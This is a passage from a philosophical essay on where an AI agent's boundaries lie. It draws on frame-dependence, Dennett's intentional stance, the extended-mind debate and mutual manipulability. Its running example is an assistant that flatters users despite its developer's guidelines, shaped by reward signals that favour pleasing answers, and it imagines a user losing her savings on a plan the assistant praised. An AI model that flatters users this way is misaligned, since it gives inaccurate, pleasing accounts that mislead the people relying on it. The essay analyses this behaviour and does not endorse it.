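Even where the developer controls the training, the model may not carry out the developer's goals. OpenAI's guidelines prohibited flattery, but its model flattered users anyway after the April update. One can reply that a company's real goal is whatever its conduct serves, such as keeping customers, and that the guidelines didn't state OpenAI's real goal. The mouse test makes this reply testable. If OpenAI were using flattery to keep customers, it would train its models to flatter less once flattery drove customers away, and it would tolerate complaints from its own testers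 as long as customers stayed. Without such evidence, the flattery looks like a side effect of the company's choices. The company could still be an agent, since people's actions have side effects too.

List's comparison of groups with AI also counts against the second claim. He sees group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures rather than electronics. Both groups and AI systems take in information from many sources and have to combine it into reasonably consistent beliefs. List takes this likeness as a reason to recognize two kinds of agent rather than treat the AI system as part of the company that built it. He argues that an AI system above some threshold of autonomy is an agent distinct from its designers, owners and operators. Similarly, a grown child is a separate agent from the parents who did much to shape them.

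He also notes that a company can act only if some of its members act, because the members make up the company, whereas an AI system's designers typically only cause it to exist and to have its character. The system may then run with little or no human input. That description is accurate for a downloaded open model. The comparison with parents is weaker for a hosted assistant, because the developer can keep rewriting its instructions and retraining its weights for as long as the service is offered.

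## The view that there is no single right place to draw the boundary

The developer of a hosted assistant continues to control it, and whether that makes the developer part of the agent seems to depend on which facts one decides to count. Some researchers conclude that there is no fact about whether any system is an agent until someone has made such choices.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for this conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They say that an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together the four choices make up a *reference frame*. A system could be an agent relative to one frame and not relative to another, just as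 a passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the ground.

### The four choices

A thermostat's boundary might enclose only the sensor and the switch, or also the heater, or also the person who sets the dial. An assistant's boundary might likewise enclose only the weights, or also the *harness*, which is the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps its records. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model and the harness together. A wider boundary could include the training pipeline or the user.

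A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the movement comes from the ball and its operator. Whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends on which causes we consider. If we consider only the room's temperature and the switch, a thermostat looks like the source of the heating. If we also consider the dial, the person who turns it looks like the source. Kenton and colleagues accept that their test for agents depends on the choice of variables in this way.

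Attributing goals requires a further choice, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. If a reward function gives every outcome a value of zero, every possible behavior earns the maximum and so pursues that goal perfectly. We need some rule for excluding goals like these, such as preferring simple or useful ones. Even official definitions differ on whose goals count, though one product could fit both of the ISO definitions that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes. In those definitions, an AI system serves "human-defined objectives", while an AI agent acts to achieve "its goals".

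Finally, whether a system adapts depends on which changes count, as in the dispute over whether a frozen model's policy changes. When a thermostat turns on the heater in a cold room, its output changes but its rule does not. The same is true of a frozen assistant that criticizes a plan when asked.

For an assistant that flatters its users, different choices lead to different agents:

| Choice | Picks out the weights | Picks out the pipeline | Picks out the user with the assistant |
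|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The model as computers run it | Data, raters, staff and training program | One user and the assistant |
| Causes considered | Prompts and replies | Guidelines, ratings and updates | Her plans, the praise and her decisions |
| Goal | Pleasing the user | High ratings | A plan she feels good about |
| Change that counts | A different reply to a different prompt | New weights after new ratings | A revised plan after a reply |

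Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

### Whether some frames are better than others

The argument shows that we have to make choices, but it does not show that those choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, remarks that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. Someone chose what to put on each map, but only the chart helps the sailor navigate.

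Moving the boundary often only changes which system is being discussed. If one person denies that a thermostat is an agent and another says that the thermostat together with its designers is one, both can be right without agency being relative to anything. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument does not rest on the boundary alone. But the choice of causes can be mistaken too, since leaving the raters out of a causal diagram does not show that they had no influence. There is also little disagreement about adaptation once people say which changes they mean, because everyone can accept that a frozen assistant's replies change and its weights do not.

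Goals are harder, because behavior alone never rules out every rival goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's *intentional stance* could help. Taking this stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the center of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would, so the attribution gains us nothing. The same is true of the rock. Dennett says that anyone is free to take the stance, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

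He also argues that goals become less arbitrary as systems become more complex. A simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states could be about almost anything. If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations of its states would fit. A current AI assistant is much closer to this complex thermostat than to the simple one.

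*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a test for when a goal explains more than a mechanism does. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. The goal of getting food unites these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers just them. By contrast, one simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does. An assistant that praises plans, agrees with opinions and softens bad news would be more like the animal if nothing simpler than a goal of pleasing people unites these habits.

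Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. We can describe a system as a device, by stating how it responds to each input, or as an agent, by stating what it tries to achieve. In one version of their method, a description loses half its initial weight for every extra bit of length. If there is one description of each kind, with lengths $\ell_{\text{agent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{device}}$, and both predict the behavior perfectly, then

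$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{2^{-\ell_{\text{agent}}}}{2^{-\ell_{\text{agent}}} + 2^{-\ell_{\text{device}}}}$$

Describing a thermostat as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device, so the probability that it is an agent is about 50%. If the agent description were three bits shorter, the probability would be 8/9, or 89%. Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, part of which can choose a move without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The intentional stance can therefore be the simpler way to describe a network even if the network only reacts.

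Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system. To compare boundaries, we would also have to agree on what to predict, as we would when choosing between a model and its instances. To predict how much next year's version will flatter users, we need to know about the pipeline, and to predict whether a user will put her savings into her plan, we need to know about both her and the assistant. These answers don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

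Even one question can have two equally good answers. In Dennett's *Real Patterns*, two imaginary bettors, Jones and Brown, predict what comes next in a stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and makes many errors. Brown uses a complicated pattern that takes more work and is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, because Jones has time to make more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and the choice between them is practical. Similarly, "this model praises 98% of plans" is a crude rule that is easy to use, while a forecast based on each user's history would be more accurate but take more work. Using the intentional stance rules out many frames and often leaves one that is best for a given purpose, but it can leave two that are equally good.

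*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) points out that if an outside agent has to define a system's boundary, an infinite regress follows, presumably because that agent needs a boundary too. The regress is a problem only if choosing a frame creates the agent. Dennett can avoid it because, in his view, patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

### The view that a language model is no agent

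Prediction may be the wrong standard. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that behavior can mislead us about what happens inside a system and make us mistake imitation for agency. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran looks for agency in how a system maintains itself. Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from a 2009 paper of his, but he reaches a very different conclusion.

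*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) holds that a genuine agent makes its own boundary. A bacterium has *individuality* because its metabolism produces the molecules it is made of, including its membrane. It has *normativity* because it would fall apart without this activity, which makes sugar good for it and poisons bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. It shows *interactional asymmetry* when it swims toward sugar, because the movement comes from the bacterium and serves its own needs. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse moves them, but the nurse is the one acting.

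Barandiaran and Almendros, who describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", argue that language models lack individuality and normativity and only partly have interactional asymmetry. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It is hard even to say whether the thing that would have to do so is the text passing through the network, the network's operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running. Nothing is at stake for the model if it answers badly, and people supply the measure of error that training reduces. The model also runs only when prompted, although tools, memory and reuse of its own earlier output can make it less passive.

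Some of their supporting claims are doubtful. They say a model has no internal state, but Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" influenced the words leading up to it. They also say a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, yet they report elsewhere that developers now often build self-checking into reasoning models.

These objections do not refute their main claim, because better reasoning would not give a model a self to maintain. But that claim is about *autonomous* agency, in which a system's goals come from its own need to keep going. They allow that if "autonomous agent" just means an automatic system that handles a series of tasks efficiently, language models with the right extensions may already qualify. An assistant could be an agent by the definition used here but not by theirs. By their stricter definition, the clearest agents in the story of the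 flattering assistant are people, namely the user, the raters and the developer's staff.

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models change how people act. A writer normally alternates between drafting and editing. Pen and paper support both activities but don't generate text. A language model that completes her sentences as she types, drawing on her earlier documents and style, takes part in the writing. Barandiaran and Almendros call this *midtended* agency because the intention takes shape between the writer and the model.

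The boundary of midtended agency includes the model without making it an agent. Suppose a user drafting a business plan accepts the suggested words "demand is certain to grow". The optimism came partly from the model, but on this view only the user can mean those words or have anything to lose by them.

### Agency by degrees

Many researchers see no need for a strict division between agents and everything else. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing one's situation, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this independently. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and turn itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see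 little reason to deny that these are agents, so long as we remember how limited they are.

This view allows a good reply to Barandiaran and Almendros. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi works out the route and avoids collisions. The taxi is less autonomous because its final goal comes from someone else, but it still plans and decides. Goals may have first arisen in nature through self-maintenance, but that may not be the only way for a system to have them.

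Chai and Railton, like List and Pettit, accept that an organized group can be an agent in its own right. If so, we can stop looking for a single correct boundary. The assistant, the user and the developer can all be agents, with different profiles.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, because we trust agents like ourselves with responsibilities, whereas we rely on machines and keep safeguards in place. Their proposed threshold is that what an agent does must depend on its own history of learning and acting, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. They judged that the language models of the time fell short of this threshold, but thought that a different architecture built around such models might meet it.

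Decisions about trust often need a yes or a no, and people can get one by drawing a line on a scale, as legislators do when they set a minimum driving age. They can draw the line elsewhere for a different decision. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions as a starting point: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it keeps pursuing a goal. Measuring these still requires a boundary, for instance around an assistant alone or around an assistant and its notes.

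### When an interested party chooses the frame

Barandiaran and Almendros warn that calling language models agents misplaces people's own agency and responsibility. If every frame were equally good, people could do this on purpose without being mistaken. Suppose a user loses her savings on a plan that an assistant praised. The developer could choose a frame that contains only prompts and replies, which excludes the reward signal and the decision to release the model. The user could blame everything on the pipeline and leave out her own failure to check the plan.

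Ranking frames by how well they predict would limit this freedom. A frame that omits the reward signal does not help predict what would happen if the developer changed that signal, so it is poorly suited to working out how to stop the flattery. But the developer could correctly reply that its frame predicts the next answer very well.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that to govern an agent we must specify what it is and is not. They say this is difficult for agents built on language models because the same prompt can produce different behavior and a small change in wording can alter an agent's apparent goals. They recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. Those measurements would not settle what purpose the boundary should serve. Someone other than the developer and the user would have to decide that, preferably before any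 financial losses occur.

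## When a cause of thinking becomes part of the thinker

Drawing a boundary around a system, for any purpose, means separating the things that belong to it from the things that only influence it. People who disagree about where the agent is can agree about all the influences. Raters affected the flattering model, the model affects its users' plans, and users' ratings may affect the next model. People first disagree about which of these causes are also parts of the agent.

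*Coupling* is a reliable, often two-way causal link between two things. *Constitution* means being part of what something is. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, illustrate the difference with a game of chess. The board and pieces are part of the game, while the pizza the players eat only gives them the energy to keep playing.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, ask why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They supply the answer that they think Andy Clark is committed to: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." (Aizawa's co-author is Fred Adams, and Maher's is Zed Adams.) The joke mocks an inference that they find throughout the literature on the extended mind and call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*:

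- X is coupled to a thinker.
- Therefore, X is part of the thinker.

The inference fails in cases that have nothing to do with minds. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle release chemicals that make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Aizawa (2010) quotes a similar example from another of their papers, in which the metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion does not spread into the air.

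The same inference fails for AI. Even if a reward signal shaped a model's behavior down to small details, it doesn't follow that the signal is part of the agent, as the nerve and thermostat examples show. The signal could still be part of the agent for some other reason.

### A mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a thinker depends on what goes on inside it, not on coupling. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process thinking. They admit that psychology has no such established theory, and they propose that thinking consists of certain sorts of causal process that involve *non-derived content*, which is meaning that does not come from a convention or an interpreter. A stop sign has derived content because people agreed on what it means. People could not give a group of neurons the meaning "dog" in this way, because nobody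 can pick out the right neurons and attach the meaning to them. Otto's notebook contains only written words, whose content is derived, so it does not meet this condition.

Clark's counterexample is a person who reasons about sets by imagining overlapping circles. The overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet the imagining is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention only explains how people came to have such images. Similarly, nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but the invention is part of the history of those images, and something else could give them their content now.

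A language model comes closer to meeting this standard than a notebook does. The words it prints have conventional meanings, but nobody decided which pattern of activity in Claude would represent "rabbit", and researchers had to discover it. Human-written text explains how the pattern arose. If Adams and Aizawa are right about the circles, that too is a fact about history and does not make the text part of the pattern.

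The other half of their proposal is harder to defend now. They argued that only the brain could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive a car, because it processes information differently from phones, digital cameras and DVD players. Machines now do all of these things. Adams and Aizawa could still say that machines do them by different principles, but would then have to specify which principles matter.

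In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, Kaplan (2012) says the idea of non-derived content is too unclear to settle a dispute about boundaries. Adams and Aizawa themselves concede that no theory of how such content arises has won wide acceptance, so it is uncertain which objects have it.

*In Search of Clarity about Parity* (Wheeler, 2011) defends the extended mind but agrees that it needs a mark of the cognitive, provided the mark doesn't favor any location in advance. Some critics point out that people remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, while a notebook shows no such pattern. Wheeler answers that memory need not match human memory in that much detail, but it must be able to store information and retrieve it to suit the context, wherever it is located.

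Even a clear mark of thinking wouldn't tell us whether a rater is part of a larger thinker. A rater's brain has non-derived content if anything does, but this shows only that the rater is a thinker.

### Parts that do not think

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies with a joke of his own. He asks why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral pattern in front of it, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. The answer is absurd only because the question assumes that one neuron could think. The neuron is still part of the system with which the monkey sees.

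Clark says that he and Chalmers meant that the right kind of coupling makes a notebook a proper part of a system that thinks, not that it makes the notebook itself think. A whole can need a property that its parts lack. For example, a moral agent may need to be able to reason about the good of others, but not every part of the agent needs that ability.

Clark answers the demand for non-derived content by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, and who can read those pictures later. The stored words have only conventional meanings, yet we would readily count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory. Reading the pictures involves states with non-derived content, and so does Otto's reading of his notebook.

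Clark also argues that a mark of the cognitive could not replace coupling. Even if everyone agreed that an object was the right kind of thing to be part of a thinker, we would still have to ask whether it was part of this thinker, another one or none. He cannot see what would settle that except some kind of coupling.

Adams and Maher think that Adams and Aizawa misdescribe the argument they attack. Its defenders claim that X and Y together make up a third thing, Z, in which X plays the same role as something we already accept as part of a mind. They don't claim that X is part of Y whenever the two are coupled. The pencil in the joke plays no such role, because the mathematician knew the answer and only wrote it down. But when someone multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, the positions of the digits help produce the answer.

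This correction matters for training. A model and the program that scores it may well make up a loop, but it doesn't follow that the scoring is part of the model, or that the loop's goals, if it has any, are the model's goals. Adams and Maher admit a further gap in the argument, which is that coupled things can make up a system that is not a thinker. A bungee jumper and the cord, for example, form a tightly coupled system, but no thinking takes place in the cord.

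### Dependence without inclusion

Robert Rupert offers a rival explanation of the same facts. His *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) describes the extended view as the claim that elements of the environment are literally parts of human thinking. On his alternative, *embedded cognition*, the brain does the thinking and depends heavily on a body and surroundings that are not part of that thinking. In Krickel's summary of this position in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, the surroundings supply inputs to the brain and receive its outputs.

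Both views predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook and that a user will plan differently if her assistant stops flattering her, so neither result favors one view over the other. The embedded view has the advantage of avoiding what Gillett and colleagues (2022) call "cognitive bloat", in which every cause of a thinker's thoughts counts as part of the thinker. If raters were part of an assistant just because they affected it, the raters' schoolteachers would be part of it too. But someone who prefers the embedded view still has to explain why the boundary falls at the brain, and pointing out that the notebook is outside the brain doesn't explain this.

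Don Ross and James Ladyman doubt that there is a real question here. They object that mature sciences such as economics and physics don't use the distinction between causing and constituting, according to a summary quoted in *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), a post on a blog about this debate. Ross and Ladyman defend a general theory on which relations are more fundamental than the objects they relate, so they unsurprisingly see little point in asking exactly where an object ends.

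Their observation may be right about physics, but neuroscientists regularly separate the parts of a mechanism from the conditions that keep it going. For example, blood flow rises in an active region of the brain, but few researchers count the blood flow as part of the thinking. People who train models need the same distinction. An engineer who wants to remove flattery has to know whether to change the running system or the process that will produce the next one.

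### Being in the loop now

Clark and Chalmers had already proposed one way to draw the line, by separating *passive* external causes from *active* ones. Their example of a passive cause comes from an older thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where a different liquid plays the role of water. A woman on Earth and her exact double there use the same word for different liquids, and so have different beliefs. They still behave identically, because the difference lies in the past, at the far end of a long causal chain. An active cause, such as Otto's notebook, affects what the person does now. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers suggest asking, "is mind in the present?"

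This test excludes a lot, but it may still admit too much, since the air in the room also affects what Otto does now. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, traces the fallacy, the worry about bloat and the confusion between embedded and extended thinking to the lack of a principled criterion of constitution. He looks for one in continuous two-way interaction. Two people carrying a table downstairs adjust to each other at every step, so their contributions to the table's path can't be cleanly separated.

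Strong interaction with a system is not enough to make something part of it. Kaplan makes this point against John Haugeland, who had proposed that a system's boundaries fall where interaction becomes sparse. A toaster depends completely on electric current, but the generator that supplies the current is not part of the toaster.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan's own test comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, who based it on experiments in neuroscience. It has two conditions, and together they make up *mutual manipulability*. Let $\varphi$ be the activity of a possible part and $\psi$ the behavior of the whole. Then

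$$\text{(M1)}\;\; \text{setting } \varphi \text{ to } \varphi_1 \text{ gives } \psi = f(\varphi_1), \qquad \text{(M2)}\;\; \text{setting } \psi \text{ to } \psi_1 \text{ gives } \varphi = g(\psi_1)$$

Changing the part changes what the whole does, and vice versa. Either effect may be a change in probabilities. Each intervention has to be *ideal*, which means roughly that it affects the other thing only through the one it targets.

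Kaplan describes two experiments in which monkeys judged how fast something was vibrating against their skin. In the 1960s, researchers found that certain neurons fired in time with the vibration. Three decades later, other researchers replaced one of the two vibrations the monkeys were comparing with electrical pulses to the same neurons, and the monkeys compared the frequencies as well as before. Because engaging in the task changed the neurons' activity, and stimulating the neurons could replace a vibration in the task, the researchers had good reason to call the neurons part of the mechanism.

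To pass the test, something must both affect a behavior and be affected by it. When experimenters roughly doubled or halved gravity, people's reaching movements changed, but reaching does not change gravity, so gravity fails. A gecko's wall also fails, because its surface affects the animal's grip but the grip doesn't change the wall. A bluefin tuna makes small whirlpools with its tail and pushes off against them, so the whirlpools and its swimming affect each other. Kaplan concludes that the whirlpools are part of the mechanism by which the tuna swims, while a current driven by the weather is only a background condition. He thinks Otto's notebook would probably pass too, because Otto rewrites it as he goes.

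For Kaplan, anything that passes the test is a part, but something that fails may still be one. In Craver's formulation, something is shown to be irrelevant only if the test fails in both directions. The test therefore doesn't settle whether a cause that works in only one direction is a part.

### What mutual manipulability leaves out

Krickel points out that Kaplan dropped Craver's condition that a part must lie within the space and time the whole occupies. Without it, the test leads to the fallacy it was supposed to prevent, which is treating a cause as a part. For example, being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other.

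The interventions also pose a problem. A whole consists of its parts, so anyone who changes the whole directly changes some part too. Critics call such an intervention *fat-handed* because it changes both at once. Krickel proposes dividing the whole's behavior into phases, so that ordinary causal experiments can test whether an early phase changes the part and whether the part changes a later phase.

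Even the repaired test accepts parts that hardly anyone would call cognitive. In one experiment that Kaplan and Krickel both discuss, people copied a pattern of colored blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorizing it, and when they had to keep their eyes still, they took about three times as long. Kaplan takes this as evidence that the eye movements are part of the mechanism. By the same reasoning, the arm movements that put the blocks in place are also part of it.

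Krickel therefore adds that a part counts as cognitive only if it appears in every version of the task that exercises the same ability. If people described where each block should go and a computer moved it, they would still use their memories but not their arms. It would take an experiment to find out whether they would still use eye movements in a version that relied on touch.

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) regard the criticisms of the original test as decisive. They also reject the replacement that Craver and others proposed in 2021, which defines a mechanism's parts as whatever lies causally between its input and its output. They argue that this turns constitution into a kind of causation, leaves "causally between" unclear and provides no way to show that something is *not* a part. The original test is still useful for deciding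 what to try changing, but its results depend on which behavior one has already chosen to explain.

### Constitution over time

Most of these tests treat causing and constituting as different relations. Philosophers usually explain constitution with objects such as a marble statue, which at any moment shares its location and matter with a piece of marble. Kirchhoff (2013), in *Extended cognition and the causal-constitutive fallacy*, argues that this picture doesn't suit processes, since a process exists only by unfolding. He proposes a form of constitution that takes time.

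*Diachronic Constitution* goes further and treats constitution in some systems as a kind of causation. When a loud noise startles people in a crowded square, their movements produce a general rush in one direction, which then carries each of them along. The individuals make up the crowd's movement by continually affecting it and being affected by it. On this account, calling the link "merely causal" doesn't rule out constitution, because sustained two-way causation is how such a system comes to have parts. Kirchhoff draws a similar conclusion about mutual manipulability in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*.

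This weakens any argument that moves directly from "it is a cause" to "it is not a part", but we still need to say which loops think. *Commentary on "Extended Cognition and the Search for the Mark of Constitution"* attributes to Krickel the related objection that constitution over time doesn't settle what is constitutive of a mind. A crowd's rush, for example, is a real pattern made of people but may not have a goal.

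### Taking responsibility for errors

Adams and Maher try to say what the notebook has that the bungee cord lacks. Their proposal is that thinking extends across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean, or, as they put it, gives a damn about getting things right. This involves three levels of self-criticism:

- **Correcting an entry.** Otto goes to 11 East 53rd Street, finds no museum, telephones, and changes "East" to "West".
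- **Correcting a rule.** He notices that notes he makes while drunk mislead him, and he changes how he makes them.
- **Giving up the practice.** A tremor makes his writing illegible, and he stops keeping a notebook.

One might object that Otto, not the notebook, does all this. Adams and Maher answer that Inga's memories don't correct themselves either, and we still count them as part of her mind. This shows that a part need not take responsibility, but it gives no reason to think that the responsible whole is larger than Otto. Responsibility here also means caring about errors, which is different from being answerable to other people for them.

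### The tests applied to four cases

We can now apply the tests to the flattering assistant. For each column of the table, we ask whether the second thing is part of the same system as the first.

| Test | Frozen model and its past training | Model in a reinforcement learning run and the scoring | Model retrained on feedback and its users | User and assistant in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
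| Mark of the cognitive (Adams and Aizawa) | Raters have it, stored text does not | Disputed for a reward model | Users have it | The user has it, disputed for the assistant |
| In the loop now (Clark and Chalmers) | No | Yes | Only around each update | Yes |
| Continuous two-way interaction (Palermos) | No | Yes, step by step | Intermittent | Yes, turn by turn |
| Mutual manipulability (Kaplan) | One direction at most | Yes | Yes, over months | Yes |
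| Constitution over time (Kirchhoff) | Only within a longer process | Yes | Yes, if the loop keeps running | Yes |
| Responsibility for meanings (Adams and Maher) | No | No, if the program runs unattended | Only through the staff | Only if the user corrects errors |

The first row doesn't separate the cases, because it concerns what kind of thing a candidate is, not what it belongs to. The results in the other rows mostly match for the frozen model and the training run, but differ more for the two cases that include people outside the company.

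*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes using Kaplan's two conditions to test pairs made up of a user and an AI assistant. Researchers would change the model's memory or training and see whether the person reasons differently. They would change the person's goals and see whether the model's outputs and internal activity change. The proposal also requires a high score on a scale of integration. It has no experimental results yet.

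The user and assistant would fairly clearly pass the two-way part of the test. If a blunt model took over after the fifth message, the user would probably trim her plan. If she decided to sell her bakery instead of opening a second one, the assistant's replies would change too. But two friends who plan a business by letter would also pass. The result supports calling the user and assistant parts of one planning process, but it gives no reason to call the assistant part of the user or to add a third agent.

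Under Krickel's extra condition, a human user is not part of the mechanism for flattery in general, because models also flatter simulated users. She may still be part of the process that leads her to overrate her own plan.

Adams and Maher's test is in tension with Clark and Chalmers's requirement of trust. Otto can satisfy both because he trusts his notebook until events show that it is wrong. A flattered user may not learn that the assistant's advice was wrong until she has lost her money. She can then change how she asks for advice or stop using the assistant, but she cannot correct its weights the way Otto corrects a page.

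**A model retrained on feedback.** Users' ratings affect the model only when the company trains an update, so between updates they are not in the loop in Clark and Chalmers's sense. Over several months, though, a more flattering model may change what users like, and their ratings then change the next model. The users resemble the tuna's whirlpools. Raters whose comparisons the company collected only once are more like the gecko's wall, because they affected the model without being affected by it.

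Whether months are too slow depends on the subject. Kaplan says the relevant science should set the timescale, and he leaves open how the test handles changes that build up over generations. For a training loop, weeks and months are the natural units. The loop also includes some self-criticism, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, but the company's staff supplied that criticism.

### Before and after release

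The training run is where Kaplan's test gives its clearest result. Suppose that in each round a model writes 1,000 answers, and a reward model gives one point to every flattering answer and none to a plain one. In the first round half the answers flatter, so the model earns 500 points. Training on those points raises flattery to 60% in the second round. (The numbers are invented.)

To check the first condition, staff could switch the points from flattering answers to plain ones after the first round. Flattery then falls to 40% in the second round instead of rising to 60%, which shows that rewards change the model's behavior. To check the second, they could leave the scoring alone and instruct the model to be blunt, so that it flatters in only 20% of its first answers. The reward model then awards 200 points instead of 500, so the model's behavior also changes its rewards.

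After release, the same interventions do nothing of the kind:

| Intervention | During the run | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the points | Next round: 40% flattery instead of 60% | Editing the old record leaves the model as it was |
| Instruct the model to be blunt | Points awarded: 200 instead of 500 | The model may flatter less, but the old points stay the same |

The model would have been different if the points given during training had been different, but nothing the frozen model does can change that past scoring. Because the influence runs in only one direction, the scoring is an ordinary cause by Craver's standard, relevant to the model but not a proven part of it.

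The phases that Krickel recommends are easy to find in a run. An instruction changes the answers, the answers change the scores, and the scores change the next round's answers. The scoring also happens during the run, so it falls within the process it is supposed to be part of. It would not be part of answering a user's question a year later. The 2021 version of the test gives the same result, because the scoring comes between one round's prompts and the next version of the weights, while the model's computations come between a user's message and the reply.

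Two details limit what the run proves. First, the model's behavior changes the reward model's activity (the scores it gives out), but not its scoring rule or the earlier comparisons behind that rule, so the run does not show that the raters who made those comparisons are part of it. Second, the test needs a way to exclude trivial parts. A busier model draws more electricity, and cutting the electricity stops the flattery, so the power supply seems to pass in both directions. But adjusting the scores could reduce flattery from 60% to 40%, which no adjustment to the current could do. Krickel reports a proposal by Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton that uses this kind of fine control to separate parts from background conditions.

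Haugeland's idea about sparse interaction gives a more mixed picture of the run. The reward model has a very thin connection to the model being trained, because it returns only a single number for each long answer. The optimizer may adjust billions of weights at every step. By that measure, the optimizer and the model are closely bound together during training, while the reward model is a separate, replaceable component.

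This makes the scoring and the model parts of a training run, but it doesn't make the scoring part of the *model*, any more than sleep is part of tiredness. An unattended run also fails Adams and Maher's test, because the program changes the model to suit the scores without checking whether the scores are a good guide to anything.

### Part of one process and cause of another

The scoring can be a part in March and only a cause in June because the whole being explained has changed from a training run to a model answering questions. Similarly, a teacher takes part in a seminar and is afterwards only a cause of what the students think, though nothing about the teacher has to change.

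Someone who believes in constitution over time can object that this divides a single process at an arbitrary date. *Diachronic Constitution* mentions the evacuation of Dunkirk, without which the Second World War would not have been the same war. The evacuation was over by June 1940 but is still part of a war that lasted until 1945. If the thing to explain is the model's whole history, from the first training data to its retirement, the training is part of it. This might be true even under Krickel's version of the test, since the company's early plans change the training, and the training changes what happens after release.

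That answer is right about the agent's career, but the career is distinct from the agent. A woman making tea can act on what she learned as a child, but her childhood is not part of her now, because it can't respond to anything she does. Under the definition used here, an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A finished training run can no longer act differently, so it cannot be part of what satisfies the definition today.

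The Twin Earth example supports the same conclusion. Two models with identical weights would give the same answers with the same probabilities, even if one had been trained by raters who liked flattery and the other's weights had happened to come from a random process. The difference in their pasts is passive, in Clark and Chalmers's sense, although it might still matter to whether a goal is truly a system's own.

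Models that a company keeps retraining allow a better reply. Clark and Chalmers allow that a part can be temporarily inactive, as some of the brain's abilities are during sleep. Perhaps the months between updates are a similar pause in an ongoing loop. On this view, a hosted model belongs to a larger system that will respond to the model's effects, while an exact copy on a stranger's laptop does not, because no one will use its conversations to train anything.

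This reply has the awkward consequence that whether the model was part of a loop in March can depend on a decision made in June. If the company cancels the next update, the model was never in a pause. We can avoid this by asking whether, in March, staff were collecting ratings, planned to train on them, and would have acted sooner if something had gone wrong. Unlike the training that first gave the model its habit of flattery, these arrangements exist while the model is in use and can respond to what it does.

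## Whether goals put there by others can be a system's own

A model can have a goal long after its training has ended, even though other people chose what the training rewarded. People also get goals from others. If a doctor wants to heal patients because her mother encouraged her to, the wish is still the doctor's. This is a reason to doubt the view that a flattering assistant's aim of pleasing users is really its developer's aim, just as a missile's target is really the target of whoever launched it.

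A goal is a system's own, in the sense used here, if the system's reasons, and not just its makers', explain its behavior.

### Behavior that someone designed and behavior that a system learned

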